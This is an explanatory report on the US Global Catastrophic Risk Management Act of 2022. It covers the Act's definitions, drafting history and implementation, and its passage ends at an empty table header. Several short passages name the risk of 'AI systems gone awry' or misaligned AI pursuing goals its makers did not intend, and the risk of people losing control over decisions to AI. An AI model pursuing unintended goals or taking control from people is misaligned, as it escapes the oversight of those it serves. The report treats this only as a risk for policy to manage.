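# The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and Its Implementation

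## What the Act orders and who must carry it out

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is a United States law on disasters large enough to set back or end human civilization. It gives duties to two officials: the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose title is Administrator. They must assess the risk of such disasters, write a strategy for keeping civilians fed, sheltered and safe when catastrophe strikes the country, test the strategy in an exercise, and report to Congress. President Joe Biden signed the Act on 23 December 2022 as part of the defense authorization for fiscal year 2023 (Public Law 117-263), where it takes up nine sections, 7301 to 7309.

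### The parent law, the agencies and the plans

A defense authorization act is the annual law in which Congress sets policy for the military and authorizes sums for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Congress enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row through 2025, and legislators often attach bills on other subjects to it, partly because it passes so dependably. The act does not provide budget authority, the legal power to commit federal money, which comes from separate appropriations acts.

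President Jimmy Carter set up FEMA in 1979, after state governors had urged him to bring the scattered federal work on disasters into one office. In March 2003 it became part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress had created in 2002 after the attacks of September 11, 2001. FEMA's main job is to coordinate, and the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) likens it to a concierge for the federal government's resources. Local officials carry out the response to a disaster, the state manages it, and FEMA brings in other federal agencies when the disaster overwhelms both. President Donald Trump has suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form, and members of Congress have introduced bills that range from making it an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it.

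FEMA does much of its work under the Stafford Act, the main US law on federal disaster aid. Only the President can issue a declaration under the Act, either for a "major disaster" or for an "emergency". Since 1988 a major disaster has meant a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An emergency is any occasion on which the President finds that states and localities need federal help. This test is easier to meet, but it makes fewer kinds of aid available. President George H. W. Bush refused Alaska a declaration after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, and the mayor of Valdez told a House subcommittee that the reason was the spill's human cause. A supervolcano, an asteroid impact or a nuclear explosion would easily fit the definition of a major disaster. As the text reads, a cyberattack that shut down the power grid without starting a fire would count only as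 an emergency. FEMA can also help without any declaration, and did so eleven times in 2022 and 2023.

The Federal Interagency Operational Plans set out how federal agencies work together before, during and after a disaster. FEMA lists four: one each for prevention, protection and mitigation, and a joint one for response and recovery. The prevention plan contains sensitive information and is not public. FEMA published the *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* in March 2023, three months after the Act became law. It has a base plan, seven functional annexes on matters such as logistics and communications, and five incident annexes, each for one kind of hazard: food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical spills. The annex that Congress ordered in the Act must instead cover catastrophes of any cause.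 FEMA reviews the plan every four years, so the next review is due in 2027.

### What the terms mean

Section 7302 contains the definitions, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress set no threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic loss, so whoever does the assessment must choose one or work without one.

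The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Many writers use the term more broadly, to include a permanent collapse that some people survive. Under the Act, a collapse with survivors counts only as a global catastrophe.

A third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", refers to the causes. These are threats, likely or unlikely, whose consequences could be severe enough to bring about either significant harm to human civilization or the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. The "either" makes the category wider than it sounds, because the infrastructure half contains no requirement of global scale: the lasting loss of one country's power grid would seem to qualify. Congress gave six examples:

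- severe global pandemics
- nuclear war
- impacts by asteroids and comets
- supervolcanoes
- sudden and severe changes to the climate
- threats, deliberate or accidental, from emerging technologies

The Act does not name the technologies. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs gave the abuse of artificial intelligence as one possible case in its report *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

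Congress used a different term, "catastrophic incident", for the planning duties. It means a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to things like the population, the economy or the work of government "in an area". Such an incident may also have a sustained national impact, quickly overwhelm state and local resources, or interrupt government badly enough to threaten national security, but the definition doesn't require any of these.

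The Act defines a basic need as any good, service or activity necessary to protect the health, safety and general welfare of US civilians. These include food, water, shelter, basic communications, basic sanitation and health services, and public safety. Electricity and fuel are not listed, but the list is open-ended, and planners could hardly provide the other needs without them.

Under these definitions, the assessment covers events that damage civilization worldwide, while the annex covers disasters in the United States, which may be confined to one region. A hurricane that emptied a large coastal city would be a catastrophic incident but far from a global catastrophe. If two distant countries fought a nuclear war and the smoke cut harvests around the world, the assessment would cover it, but the annex would apply only once the shortages amounted to a disaster inside the United States.

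Congress narrowed the gap somewhat by telling the planners to assume very harsh conditions, including crippled infrastructure and state and local governments that barely function, which rules out planning for an ordinary bad hurricane. But the event they plan for still need not be global, and in a global catastrophe a country might lose the imports and foreign help it could normally count on. Section 7305 also does not require the planners to use the assessment's findings. DHS could produce an excellent study of supervolcanoes and a competent but unrelated annex on regional disasters, and still comply with the wording of both sections.

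### The duties in order

| Section | Duty | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7303 | Coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk | The Secretary and the Administrator, with the federal partners | None stated |
| 7304 | Report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk | The Secretary, in coordination with the Administrator | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
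| 7305 | Add to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan an annex with a strategy for the civilian population | The Secretary, in coordination with the Administrator and the federal partners | None stated |
| 7306 | Lead a national exercise to test the strategy | The Administrator | Within one year of adding the annex |
| 7307 | Recommend to Congress preparations and further legal authorities | The Secretary, in coordination with the Administrator and the federal partners | None stated |
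| 7308 | Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | The Secretary, in coordination with the Administrator | Within one year of the exercise |

Only the report under section 7304 has a calendar deadline. The assessment has no deadline of its own, but the report must be based on it, so in practice the two share a deadline. The deadlines for the exercise and the final report each start to run only when the previous step is complete, and the first step, the annex, has no deadline.

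The report under section 7304 must cover nine matters, beginning with expert estimates of the risk over the next thirty years. It goes to four committees: Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and Armed Services in the Senate, and Transportation and Infrastructure and Armed Services in the House. The list omits the House Committee on Homeland Security, which also oversees FEMA. The report after the exercise must go to Congress as a whole, and the Secretary may include the section 7307 recommendations in it.

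The annex must contain a strategy to provide for the basic needs of people in the United States affected by a catastrophic incident. The strategy must also set out how to coordinate with state, local and tribal governments, companies and relief charities, encourage people and communities to prepare so that they do not have to rely on government relief, and arrange help from allied countries. Congress wanted this in "each" operational plan, so a single annex to the response and recovery plan would not satisfy the wording, even though a strategy for food and shelter most naturally belongs there.

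Sections 7306 to 7308 appear in the U.S. Code only as a note beneath the section on the annex, but they are still law.

The duties belong to the offices, whoever holds them. As of autumn 2026, the Secretary is Markwayne Mullin and the Administrator is Cameron Hamilton. *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut* (Heckman, 2026) describes Mullin defending plans for a smaller FEMA. Hamilton is the only witness listed on the notice for *Beyond the Storm*, a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing on FEMA's readiness scheduled for 19 November 2026. Within FEMA, much of the drafting would presumably fall to the national planning branch, which, according to FEMA, develops the response and recovery plan and its incident annexes.

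### The federal partners

Section 7303(b) lists the officials whose senior designees the Secretary and the Administrator must involve. Two work in the White House: the President's national security adviser and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nine are heads of departments, and for most of these Congress also named particular subordinates:

- State, with its under secretary for arms control
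- Justice, with the director of the FBI
- Energy, with the officials for nuclear security and for science
- Health and Human Services, with the officials for preparedness and for global affairs
- Commerce, with the under secretaries for oceans and atmosphere and for standards and technology
- Interior, with the director of the US Geological Survey
- Treasury
- Defense, with the civil works leadership of the Army and the commander of the Army Corps of Engineers
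- Transportation

The remaining partners are the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (with its water office), the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the National Science Foundation and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The Secretary and the Administrator may add others.

Much of the list consists of agencies that handle particular threats. NASA looks for asteroids, the Geological Survey monitors volcanoes, and the preparedness office at Health and Human Services deals with pandemics. The absence of the Department of Agriculture is hard to explain, because food comes first among the basic needs and much of the death toll from several of the listed threats would come from failed harvests. The list also omits the Director of National Intelligence, whom the Senate committee's version had included. DHS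 can invite both under the catch-all for other stakeholders, but it does not have to.

USAID, another partner, has nearly ceased to exist. The State Department took over select USAID functions in July 2025, including foreign assistance programs, according to the State Department OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of State's Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs Transferred* (2026). Congress had not agreed to abolish the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *USAID Under the Trump Administration* notes that the President's temporary power to reorganize it expired in 1999 and that Congress has not renewed it. The Act therefore still requires coordination with the head of USAID. The State Department, which the Act also lists, can probably fill most of the gap.

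### Orders without new power or money

Section 7309 contains two rules of construction, which are instructions on how to read the rest of the Act. The first preserves the Administrator's existing authority over civilian emergencies under the Stafford Act and the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, the 2006 law that reorganized FEMA. Ordinary disaster relief law, including its distinction between emergencies and major disasters, would therefore still govern the response to a catastrophe.

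Under the second rule, the Secretary gains no new authority except "to coordinate and facilitate the development of the assessments and reports" that the Act requires. This exception does not cover the annex or the exercise, so DHS and FEMA must rely on the powers they already had for those. Those powers are probably enough, since FEMA was writing interagency plans and running national exercises before 2022.

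Getting other departments to contribute is harder, because the Act places the duty to coordinate only on the Secretary and the Administrator. No provision orders the Secretary of Energy, for example, to send a designee, share data or lend staff, and one cabinet secretary cannot give orders to another. The Senate committee's version had placed most of the duties on the President, who can give orders to cabinet secretaries. The Act also gives the Secretary no means of carrying out the strategy's recommendations. If the planners conclude that utilities should stock spare transformers or that states should store grain, the Secretary cannot use the Act to compel them to do so. Section 7307 instead has the Secretary ask Congress for the missing powers.

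The Act neither appropriates money nor authorizes an appropriation, and the defense law that contains it provides no budget authority. Congress also did not know what the bill would cost agencies to implement. The Congressional Budget Office had not calculated that cost in the estimate that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs printed with its report.

The duties are still mandatory. Marchsteiner (2021), in *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?*, explains that a reporting requirement in a statute is legally binding, whereas one that appears only in a committee's report lacks the force of law. In *In re Aiken County* (2013), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its legally required review of the proposed Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site. The court held that the President must follow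 a statutory mandate, regardless of any disagreement with the policy, as long as appropriated money is available and there is no constitutional objection to the law. But if Congress appropriates nothing for a program, the executive cannot go ahead with it.

On that reasoning, DHS would have a weak case for doing nothing. The department and FEMA receive operating money every year, and a study, a planning document and an exercise cost little compared with disaster relief. But they have no money reserved for the Act. The work has to compete for staff with hurricane and wildfire response, and the Act sets no penalty for finishing late.

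## How the bill was written, narrowed and passed

Senators Rob Portman (R-Ohio) and Gary Peters (D-Michigan) introduced the Act as S. 4488 on 23 June 2022. Their bill put the President in charge of the work and gave the White House 90 days to set up a committee for it. Six months later Congress enacted a version that gives the President no duties and creates no committee. The successive drafts show when each provision was dropped, but they seldom show the reason.

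### Where the idea came from

Portman based his public case for the bill on the pandemic, saying that COVID-19 had revealed "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared". The quotation comes from the committee's press release *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, which followed the committee's vote in August. In an earlier release, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Peters had argued more generally that a country is more secure if it can keep functioning through a catastrophe, and that threats this unlikely are hard to see coming.

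Both releases name new strains of disease, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes and solar flares as examples. In the earlier one, the committee warned only that people might abuse artificial intelligence, while in the August one it also mentioned "AI systems gone awry". A commenter in *Two US Senators have introduced a bipartisan bill*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, wondered whether the sponsors were thinking only of misuse or also of misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The bill covers both, because its list of threats, from the first draft to the law, includes "intentional or accidental" ones from emerging technologies.

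In its report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs relied on two publications from 2021. It cited *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021*, by the Global Challenges Foundation, on the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, catastrophic climate change, ecological collapse and the abuse of AI. The other was *Global Trends 2040*, by the National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies. The committee cited it to show that technology both creates and reduces existential risk, and that strategies for unlikely disasters can give a country some resilience, even though preparing for such disasters may be difficult and expensive.

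The senators' list of threats differs from those in these sources. The six examples in each version of the bill omit ecological collapse and the solar flares mentioned in the press releases. The list is only illustrative, so DHS can still assess both.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, supported the bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*. It argued that hurricanes, earthquakes, cyberattacks and pandemics had shown how vulnerable societies are, and that governments looked badly unprepared. Portman and Peters had already introduced the bill by then, so the statement doesn't show that the Federation helped draft it. The bill's title was always the "Management" Act, though the Federation called it the "Preparedness" Act and the committee's press releases called it the "Mitigation" Act.

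### The committee's rewrite in August

The bill went to a committee led by its sponsors, with Peters as chairman and Portman as the senior Republican. Meanwhile, two House Republicans took up the text, and one of them, Mark Green of Tennessee, offered it almost word for word as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The draft printed in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022) is dated 5 July, so the plan to attach the proposal to the defense bill existed within twelve days of its introduction in the Senate.

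Michael McCaul of Texas introduced a House version, H.R. 8574, on 28 July. The Congressional Research Service classed it as identical to the Senate bill, according to the bill tracker The Lobby News. The House referred it to the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the Committee on Foreign Affairs. It went to a subcommittee on emergency management the next day, and ProPublica's record lists no major action after that.

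On 3 August the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs replaced the whole text with a substitute from Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and approved it by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. The committee did not list Portman among the ten senators present, although it reported in the same account that he offered the substitute at the meeting. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, became cosponsors three days later.

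The substitute changed the bill more than the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' description suggests. The committee said that the substitute incorporated "agency technical drafting assistance", clarified terms, added members to the interagency committee, changed the requirements for reports and the exercise, and protected the FEMA Administrator's existing authority. The more extensive changes are visible in the two texts that the Senate committee printed together, with the old one struck through and the new one in italics.

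The largest change was to the strategy for civilians. In June the senators had asked for a free-standing strategy within one year of enactment, a plan to implement it within another 90 days, a national exercise within a year of that plan, and a report to Congress within a year of the exercise. If Congress had enacted those deadlines on 23 December 2022, the last report would have been due in March 2026. In August the sponsors' own committee made the strategy an annex to the existing interagency plans, with no deadline, and dropped the separate implementation plan. The exercise and the final report kept their one-year limits, but those now depended on when the President, who still had the duty in this version, added the annex. The weakest point in the Act's timetable therefore predates the final negotiations over the defense bill by four months.

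There was a reasonable case for using an annex, since FEMA and its partners already work from the interagency plans and a separate White House strategy might have gone unused. But the committee could have asked for an annex and kept the one-year deadline, and its report does not explain why it dropped the deadline. The report's summary still describes an exercise to test "the implementation plan", which the committee had deleted.

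The substitute also broadened the definition of a catastrophic incident. The June text required damage to multiple levels of the country's critical infrastructure, severe enough to threaten the civilian population. The August definition, which is now law, requires only extraordinary damage or disruption "in an area". The change probably made the annex easier to fit into FEMA's ordinary planning but weakened its connection with global catastrophe.

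Other changes in August strengthened the bill. They required the risk report every ten years instead of once, and added sanitation and health services to the list of basic needs. But the bill also dropped the exercise's list of required participants, which had included state and local governments and the owners of critical infrastructure.

### From the President to the Secretary

On 11 October, Jack Reed, who was managing the defense bill in the Senate, submitted a third version for Peters and Portman as part of a long amendment to that bill. The Congressional Record (2022) shows it first in a package of homeland security measures, including measures on satellite cybersecurity, the safety of houses of worship and mental health care after disasters. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", which here meant that senators could call it up later.

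The October version replaced the President with the Secretary of Homeland Security throughout and removed the interagency committee. Under the August text, a senior representative of the President and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience would have co-chaired that committee. Its members now became a list of officials for the Secretary to consult, and the FEMA Administrator was just one of them. The list left out the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Intelligence Council, although the congressional committee had cited the council's forecast as a reason for the bill. It added the Secretary of Transportation.

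Peters and Portman also removed the report on continuity of government, the requirement that the risk report be unclassified and the requirement that the strategy be public. The August version required the strategy to describe actions "the President will take" to meet people's basic needs. In October, a smaller change accompanied the change of responsible official: these became actions "the Federal Government should take", the wording now in the law. This turned what would have been a commitment by the President into something closer to advice.

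### The budget estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, sent its figures on 9 November in a table covering several of the committee's bills. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs printed the row for S. 4488 in its report:

- Direct spending, which permanent law provides without a yearly vote, would not change between 2023 and 2032.
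- The effect on revenue over the same ten years would be between zero and $500,000.
- The bill would impose no mandates on states, local governments or companies.
- For spending that depends on annual appropriations, from 2023 to 2027, the entry is "Not estimated".

Nearly all the real costs fall in the last category: staff for the committee, the risk study, the planning and the exercise. The CBO's estimate of zero direct spending therefore means only that the bill would not release money by itself. It does not show that the work would cost little or nothing. The estimate also applies to the August version of the bill, which included a presidential committee and a continuity report. By November the sponsors had filed a different version.

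### The report of 13 December and the signature

The committee reported S. 4488 to the Senate on 13 December, more than four months after approving it. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar but never received a separate vote. Congress instead passed the Act as part of the defense bill, by then numbered H.R. 7776, which the President signed on 23 December (White House, 2022).

Lawyers and officials often use committee reports to find out what Congress meant by a provision. The committee's report on this bill describes the August text, which put the President in charge, and does not mention the October amendment. It is therefore useful for understanding the Act's purpose and the definitions that did not change, but unreliable on who must do what.

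The Act also soon lost its lead sponsor, Portman, who was retiring at the end of that Congress, as a commenter noted in a discussion of the bill on the Effective Altruism Forum. He would therefore not be in the Senate when the first report was due.

### The bill and the law compared

The table follows the main provisions through the four versions.

| Provision | Introduced, 23 June | Committee version, 3 August | Amendment, 11 October | Law, 23 December |
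|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The President, with an interagency committee | The President, with an interagency committee | The Secretary | The Secretary and the Administrator |
| Report on the risks | Once | Every ten years | Every ten years | Every ten years |
| Deadline for the civilian strategy | One year | None | None | None |
| Report on continuity of government | Yes | Yes | No | No |
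| Unclassified report and public strategy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director of National Intelligence | Member | Member | Not listed | Not listed |
| Chair of the Federal Reserve | Member | Member | Consulted | Not listed |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Period for forecasting changes in the risk | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| Limit on the Secretary's authority | No | No | No | Yes |

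Removing the presidential committee moved the work to a department that cannot give orders to the others, and it also removed an early deadline. The committee provision would have required the President to set up the body by 23 March 2023, so Congress could easily have seen early on whether anyone had started. Under the law as passed, Congress could not notice a failure until the risk report itself was due, nine months later.

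The continuity report was a large piece of the original design, and both of the sponsors' press releases put it near the top. Continuity of operations plans are meant to keep individual agencies working in a disaster, and continuity of government plans do the same for the government as a whole. Under the August text, the President had to report on whether these plans could keep essential national functions going after a global catastrophe, in general and for particular threats. The same report had to cover:

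- whether the presidential orders behind the plans needed revision
- gaps in technology
- a budget proposal
- new legislation
- a way to involve senior leaders more in exercises

It would have been due 180 days after the risk report, or about June 2024.

Continuity planning rests on presidential orders, so it continues without the report. But removing the report leaves a gap in the civilian strategy. The planners must assume that state and local governments barely function and that the military is too busy to help much, but they don't have to make a similar assumption about the civilian federal government. Their strategy may therefore depend on that government working more or less normally, and the Act no longer includes the study that would have tested whether it could.

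The August text required the report and the strategy to be open, but allowed a classified annex to the report and a restricted annex to the strategy. The text in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title contains neither rule, so DHS may publish both documents, but it may also send Congress a classified report and keep the strategy inside the government. Withholding the strategy would be awkward because it is supposed to encourage households and towns to prepare for themselves.

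Several cuts came only after October. The Chair of the Federal Reserve was removed from the list of officials, and the financial sector was removed from the list of industries whose possible disruption planners should consider. Treasury remained a partner, and the list of industries is open-ended, so planners can still ask how people would buy food if the payment system failed, though the final text doesn't prompt them to.

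The review of intelligence collection, early warning and detection systems was also cut. It would have required DHS to say how well the government could detect particular threats in advance, which is separate from how likely they are. DHS can still touch on this in the report, which must explain what limits its ability to assess the risks.

Experts must still estimate the total risk over the next thirty years, but the report now only has to explain whether and why the risk will rise or fall over the next ten. The forecast may have been shortened to match the ten-year interval between reports. For threats that could look very different in 2045 than in 2030, especially emerging technologies, the shorter forecast leaves out the years that are hardest to judge and possibly the most dangerous.

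The rule on expert advice also became weaker, though less obviously. Up to October the text called for regular consultation with experts on global catastrophic and existential risks, including some from universities, companies and other non-governmental institutions. The law calls for experts on the six named threats without specifying where they should work, so government volcanologists and weapons specialists would qualify. But the cumulative estimate requires someone to consider how the risk from volcanoes adds to the risk from pandemics or nuclear war, and a volcanologist has no special insight into that. However, the law does require the Secretary to share what the experts say with the federal partners, which the earlier versions did not.

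The definitions changed as well. In October the bill still defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. The U.S. Code omits "destroy", which makes little practical difference because an event that destroyed civilization would also harm it. The change to the definition of the threats matters more. It no longer mentions extinction, and a threat that could cause critical infrastructure to fail now qualifies for the list. DHS already protects infrastructure, so this change brings the Act closer to the department's existing work.

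The final drafters also added the limit on the Secretary's authority. They changed the October text, which had the Secretary "conduct" the assessment and "consult" other officials, so that the Secretary and the Administrator "coordinate" it. Both edits make DHS a convener with no authority to direct anyone else's experts. The same rewrite gave FEMA a somewhat larger role, since the Administrator shares responsibility for the assessment and leads the exercise, which the October text had assigned to DHS in general.

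### Who asked for the changes

The published record only partly explains the changes to the bill. The committee said that agencies helped draft the August substitute, but it did not name them or say which edits were theirs. The Congressional Record contains only the text of the October amendment, with no explanation from Peters or Portman.

The revisions spared the White House a committee, a reporting duty and a review of its continuity plans. They removed the intelligence agencies as participants in October and the review of those agencies' performance by December. They also dropped the Federal Reserve entirely. These changes are what one would expect if each institution had asked to be left alone. But most of the listed departments stayed on the list, including some with little obvious interest in the work, and Transportation was added.

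Committee jurisdiction could explain many of the same cuts. Separate committees oversee the intelligence agencies and the Federal Reserve, and a bill that mentions either gives another chairman a reason to object. Sponsors trying to add a homeland security measure to a defense bill before the session ends have a strong incentive to delete such mentions, whether or not the agency complained. This explanation fits the public strategy and the unclassified report less well, because neither fell under another committee's jurisdiction. Settling the question would require the correspondence between the committees and the agencies, or an account from staff who worked on the text.

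## Commissioning the risk assessment and setting its scope

For the first duty, the assessment of global catastrophic risk, DHS's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA hired the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), which the nonprofit research organization RAND runs for DHS. The center's 236-page study, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, covers the six threats that Congress named. It contains most of what the Act requires on each individual threat, but much less of what the Act requires on the risk as a whole.

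### The commission and its timetable

HSOAC is a federally funded research and development center, a type of private institute that does independent analysis for a government sponsor. According to RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024), the Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the Secretary set up such centers through the Under Secretary for Science and Technology. That explains why the Science and Technology Directorate sponsored the study, although the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act gives it no duties. DHS and HSOAC agree on each project under a separate task order.

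The Act's wording made it easy to use a contractor because the Secretary only has to coordinate the assessment, which someone else can write.

In 2016, DHS's policy office had also asked RAND to identify the greatest natural and man-made risks to homeland security, and RAND (2018) described a method for comparing them. Henry Willis, the lead author of that report, also led the 2024 assessment. FEMA already had its own national risk assessment, which covers the most catastrophic threats to the United States. Both efforts considered only national consequences, so the global scale of the new assessment was a change.

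The "23" in the task order's number, 70RSAT23FR0000099, is the fiscal year in which DHS issued it. DHS must therefore have placed the order between the signing of the Act in December 2022 and the end of September 2023. When the researchers ran their database searches on 11 September 2023, more than eight of the twelve months that Congress had allowed for the report had passed.

The study came out at the end of October 2024, ten months after the report to Congress was due. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), dated 31 October, announced it as new, and Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) placed its publication two weeks before 13 November. A year would have been little time for nineteen authors to work across six fields and complete peer review. Because of the delay, the study appeared within a week of the presidential election, so most of the follow-up fell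 to an administration that had not ordered it.

### What legal standing the study has

The Act requires the Secretary to report to Congress, but the 2024 assessment is a research report by a contractor. Its preface describes it as useful "in informing FEMA's response" to the Act, which makes it an input to the statutory report. The assessment also states that its results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy".

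That disclaimer is probably standard wording, since HSOAC's annual report carries nearly the same sentence, and it does not mean that DHS disliked the findings. But Congress ordered an assessment from the Secretary, and the disclaimer leaves Congress with only RAND's conclusions until the Secretary adopts them.

It is unclear whether the Secretary ever sent the committees a separate report. The lack of an easily found public copy is weak evidence that none exists, because departments send many reports to committees without publishing them and the Act allows this one to be classified. The Secretary may also have forwarded the RAND study with a covering letter. The most direct proof would be an entry in the Congressional Record, which normally lists reports and letters each chamber receives from the executive branch. Any report that relied on the finished study must have missed the 23 December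 2023 deadline.

Outsiders have tended to overlook the distinction. Pielke, for example, wrote that the Department of Homeland Security "published" the assessment, as if it were the department's own.

A second legal problem concerns the requirement that the Secretary's report draw on input from the federal partners. The federal officials whom Willis and colleagues thank by name come from DHS, FEMA and the Department of Health and Human Services, and only Health and Human Services is on the list of partners. They name nobody from NASA, the Geological Survey, the Department of Energy or the Pentagon. But they also thank "many others unnamed", and DHS could have consulted the partners without RAND. The acknowledgments therefore don't show that the coordination failed to happen, but they are a reason to ask DHS for a record of it.

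### Why the study covers six threats

Congress named the six threats only as examples, and the U.S. Code separately requires a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones. Willis and colleagues assessed only those six. They wrote that the Act had "narrowly identified" them, which is hard to reconcile with the text. The best support for their reading is the clause on consulting experts, which names the same six subjects.

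The requirement for a comprehensive list became narrower in practice. One of the tasks the researchers set themselves was to identify unlikely scenarios "associated with the assessed threats and hazards". This gives Congress a fuller picture of how a volcanic eruption, for example, could unfold, but it cannot identify threats beyond the six assessed.

The last of the Act's examples, threats from "emerging technologies", does not specify which technologies. The researchers chose artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology (designing or redesigning organisms and their parts). This was sensible, since the bill's sponsors had mentioned both AI and biotechnology accidents in their press releases. The researchers gave AI its own chapter and put synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics. But synthetic biology does not fit entirely within a chapter on human disease, because an engineered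 organism that destroyed crops would threaten civilization without making anyone ill.

Large-scale geoengineering, which would alter the atmosphere to cool or warm the planet, is another emerging technology that could have qualified. The researchers list it as an option for limiting climate change and the effects of a supervolcano. They warn that it could create risks of its own, but they do not assess it as a threat.

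Solar storms are the strangest omission. The sponsors had named solar flares as a reason for the bill, and a storm that destroyed power grids would seem to meet the Act's test of systemic failure of critical infrastructure. The researchers even used a severe solar storm to show how their approach to reducing risk works. The approach comes from the risk analyst M. Granger Morgan, and it looks for four points at which people can intervene:

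- They can make the harm less likely, in this case by relying less on electricity.
- They can interrupt the way it happens, by shielding equipment or switching it off automatically when a warning comes.
- They can limit the damage, with spare transformers and small local grids.
- They can improve the recovery, with stocks of food and well-funded repair operations.

The study applies these four steps to each of its six threats, so a reader learns what to do about a solar storm but not how likely or destructive one would be.

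There is a fair case for a narrow scope, because only one to three researchers worked on each threat and spreading them over a dozen would have produced thin chapters. The assessment also acknowledges that the world has faced other catastrophic risks and that new ones could emerge at any time, and it calls for continued scanning. But listing other candidates takes far less work than assessing them, and a few pages with a sentence on each would have met much of what Congress required.

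### How the researchers measured catastrophe

Congress set no threshold for a global catastrophe, so the researchers had to decide what would count. One definition they considered, from a paper for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers events that kill more than 10 million people or cause more than $10 trillion in damage. They noted that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet civilization continues. They also objected that the definition seems to leave out slow harms such as climate change and considers only deaths and financial damage.

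Willis and colleagues kept this threshold as one measure among others and built their assessment on four categories of consequence.

| Category | What it covers | Scale, from least to most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Deaths within a few years | Millions or fewer; tens of millions; hundreds of millions; billions or more |
| Ecosystem instability | Disruption of the natural systems that people depend on | Less than significant degradation; significant degradation; a shift to a fundamentally different state; destruction |
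| Societal instability | Disruption of economies and governments | Economic losses of varying extent; governance failures of varying degree |
| Reduced human capability | Loss of health, social ties or control over one's surroundings | Less than significant loss; significant loss of some capabilities; complete loss of all |

For the last three categories, the researchers also considered how far the damage would spread, from a region to the whole globe, and how long it would last, from months to centuries.

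One argument against counting only deaths is that an event could kill relatively few people and still be a catastrophe. If governments and social structures broke down so badly that civil society stopped working, that would set back civilization whatever the death toll. Counting only deaths could also hide useful ways to reduce risk, such as measures that keep a government running.

The researchers also drew on studies of how people judge risk. People react to dread, to delayed effects and to whether they can control their exposure. They grow numb as death tolls rise, so a bare estimate of hundreds of millions of deaths may move the public less than expected. An assessment meant to support decisions has to describe the features people respond to.

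The researchers also wanted a framework that people with different ethical views could use, and categories such as health and social stability matter to people on all sides. Under utilitarianism, which holds that the right action produces the most overall well-being, extinction may matter more than anything else because it would prevent perhaps 80 trillion future lives. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that such reasoning creates a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Other critics give priority to justice, or to special duties toward people alive today.

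They also cite the Act, but this part of their argument is weaker. To explain what a setback to civilization involves, they use the Act's definition of a catastrophic incident, which belongs to the planning duties. That definition shows which kinds of harm Congress had in mind, but not how large those harms must be on a global scale.

The category of human capability comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of what people need to live well. The authors concede that it is the hardest of the four categories to define, and they deliberately define it loosely. It seems most useful for assessing AI risks, because people could lose control over important decisions without dying or becoming poorer, and the other three categories might barely capture that loss.

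The scales have two weaknesses. The societal instability scale has no defined levels and refers only to varying losses and failures, so two analysts could rate the same event quite differently. The mortality scale ends at "billions or more", which puts a war that most people survive in the same band as extinction, although the Act treats these as different risks.

A separate diagram partly makes up for the second weakness. It sorts outcomes into four levels (not catastrophic, catastrophic, collapse of civilization, and extinction) and rates how well researchers understand whether humanity would recover from each. The authors are highly confident only that people can recover from lesser disasters and that extinction is permanent. Their confidence is medium for catastrophes short of collapse, because history offers some examples of recovery, and low for the collapse of civilization.

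Each chapter mainly covers a threat's direct effects. The researchers did not combine the four categories into a single score, so the study supports comparisons between threats but doesn't rank them.

### The nine required matters

The table compares the nine matters that section 7304(b) requires with the content of the 2024 assessment.

| Required matter | What the 2024 assessment contains | Result | Chapter |
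|---|---|---|---|
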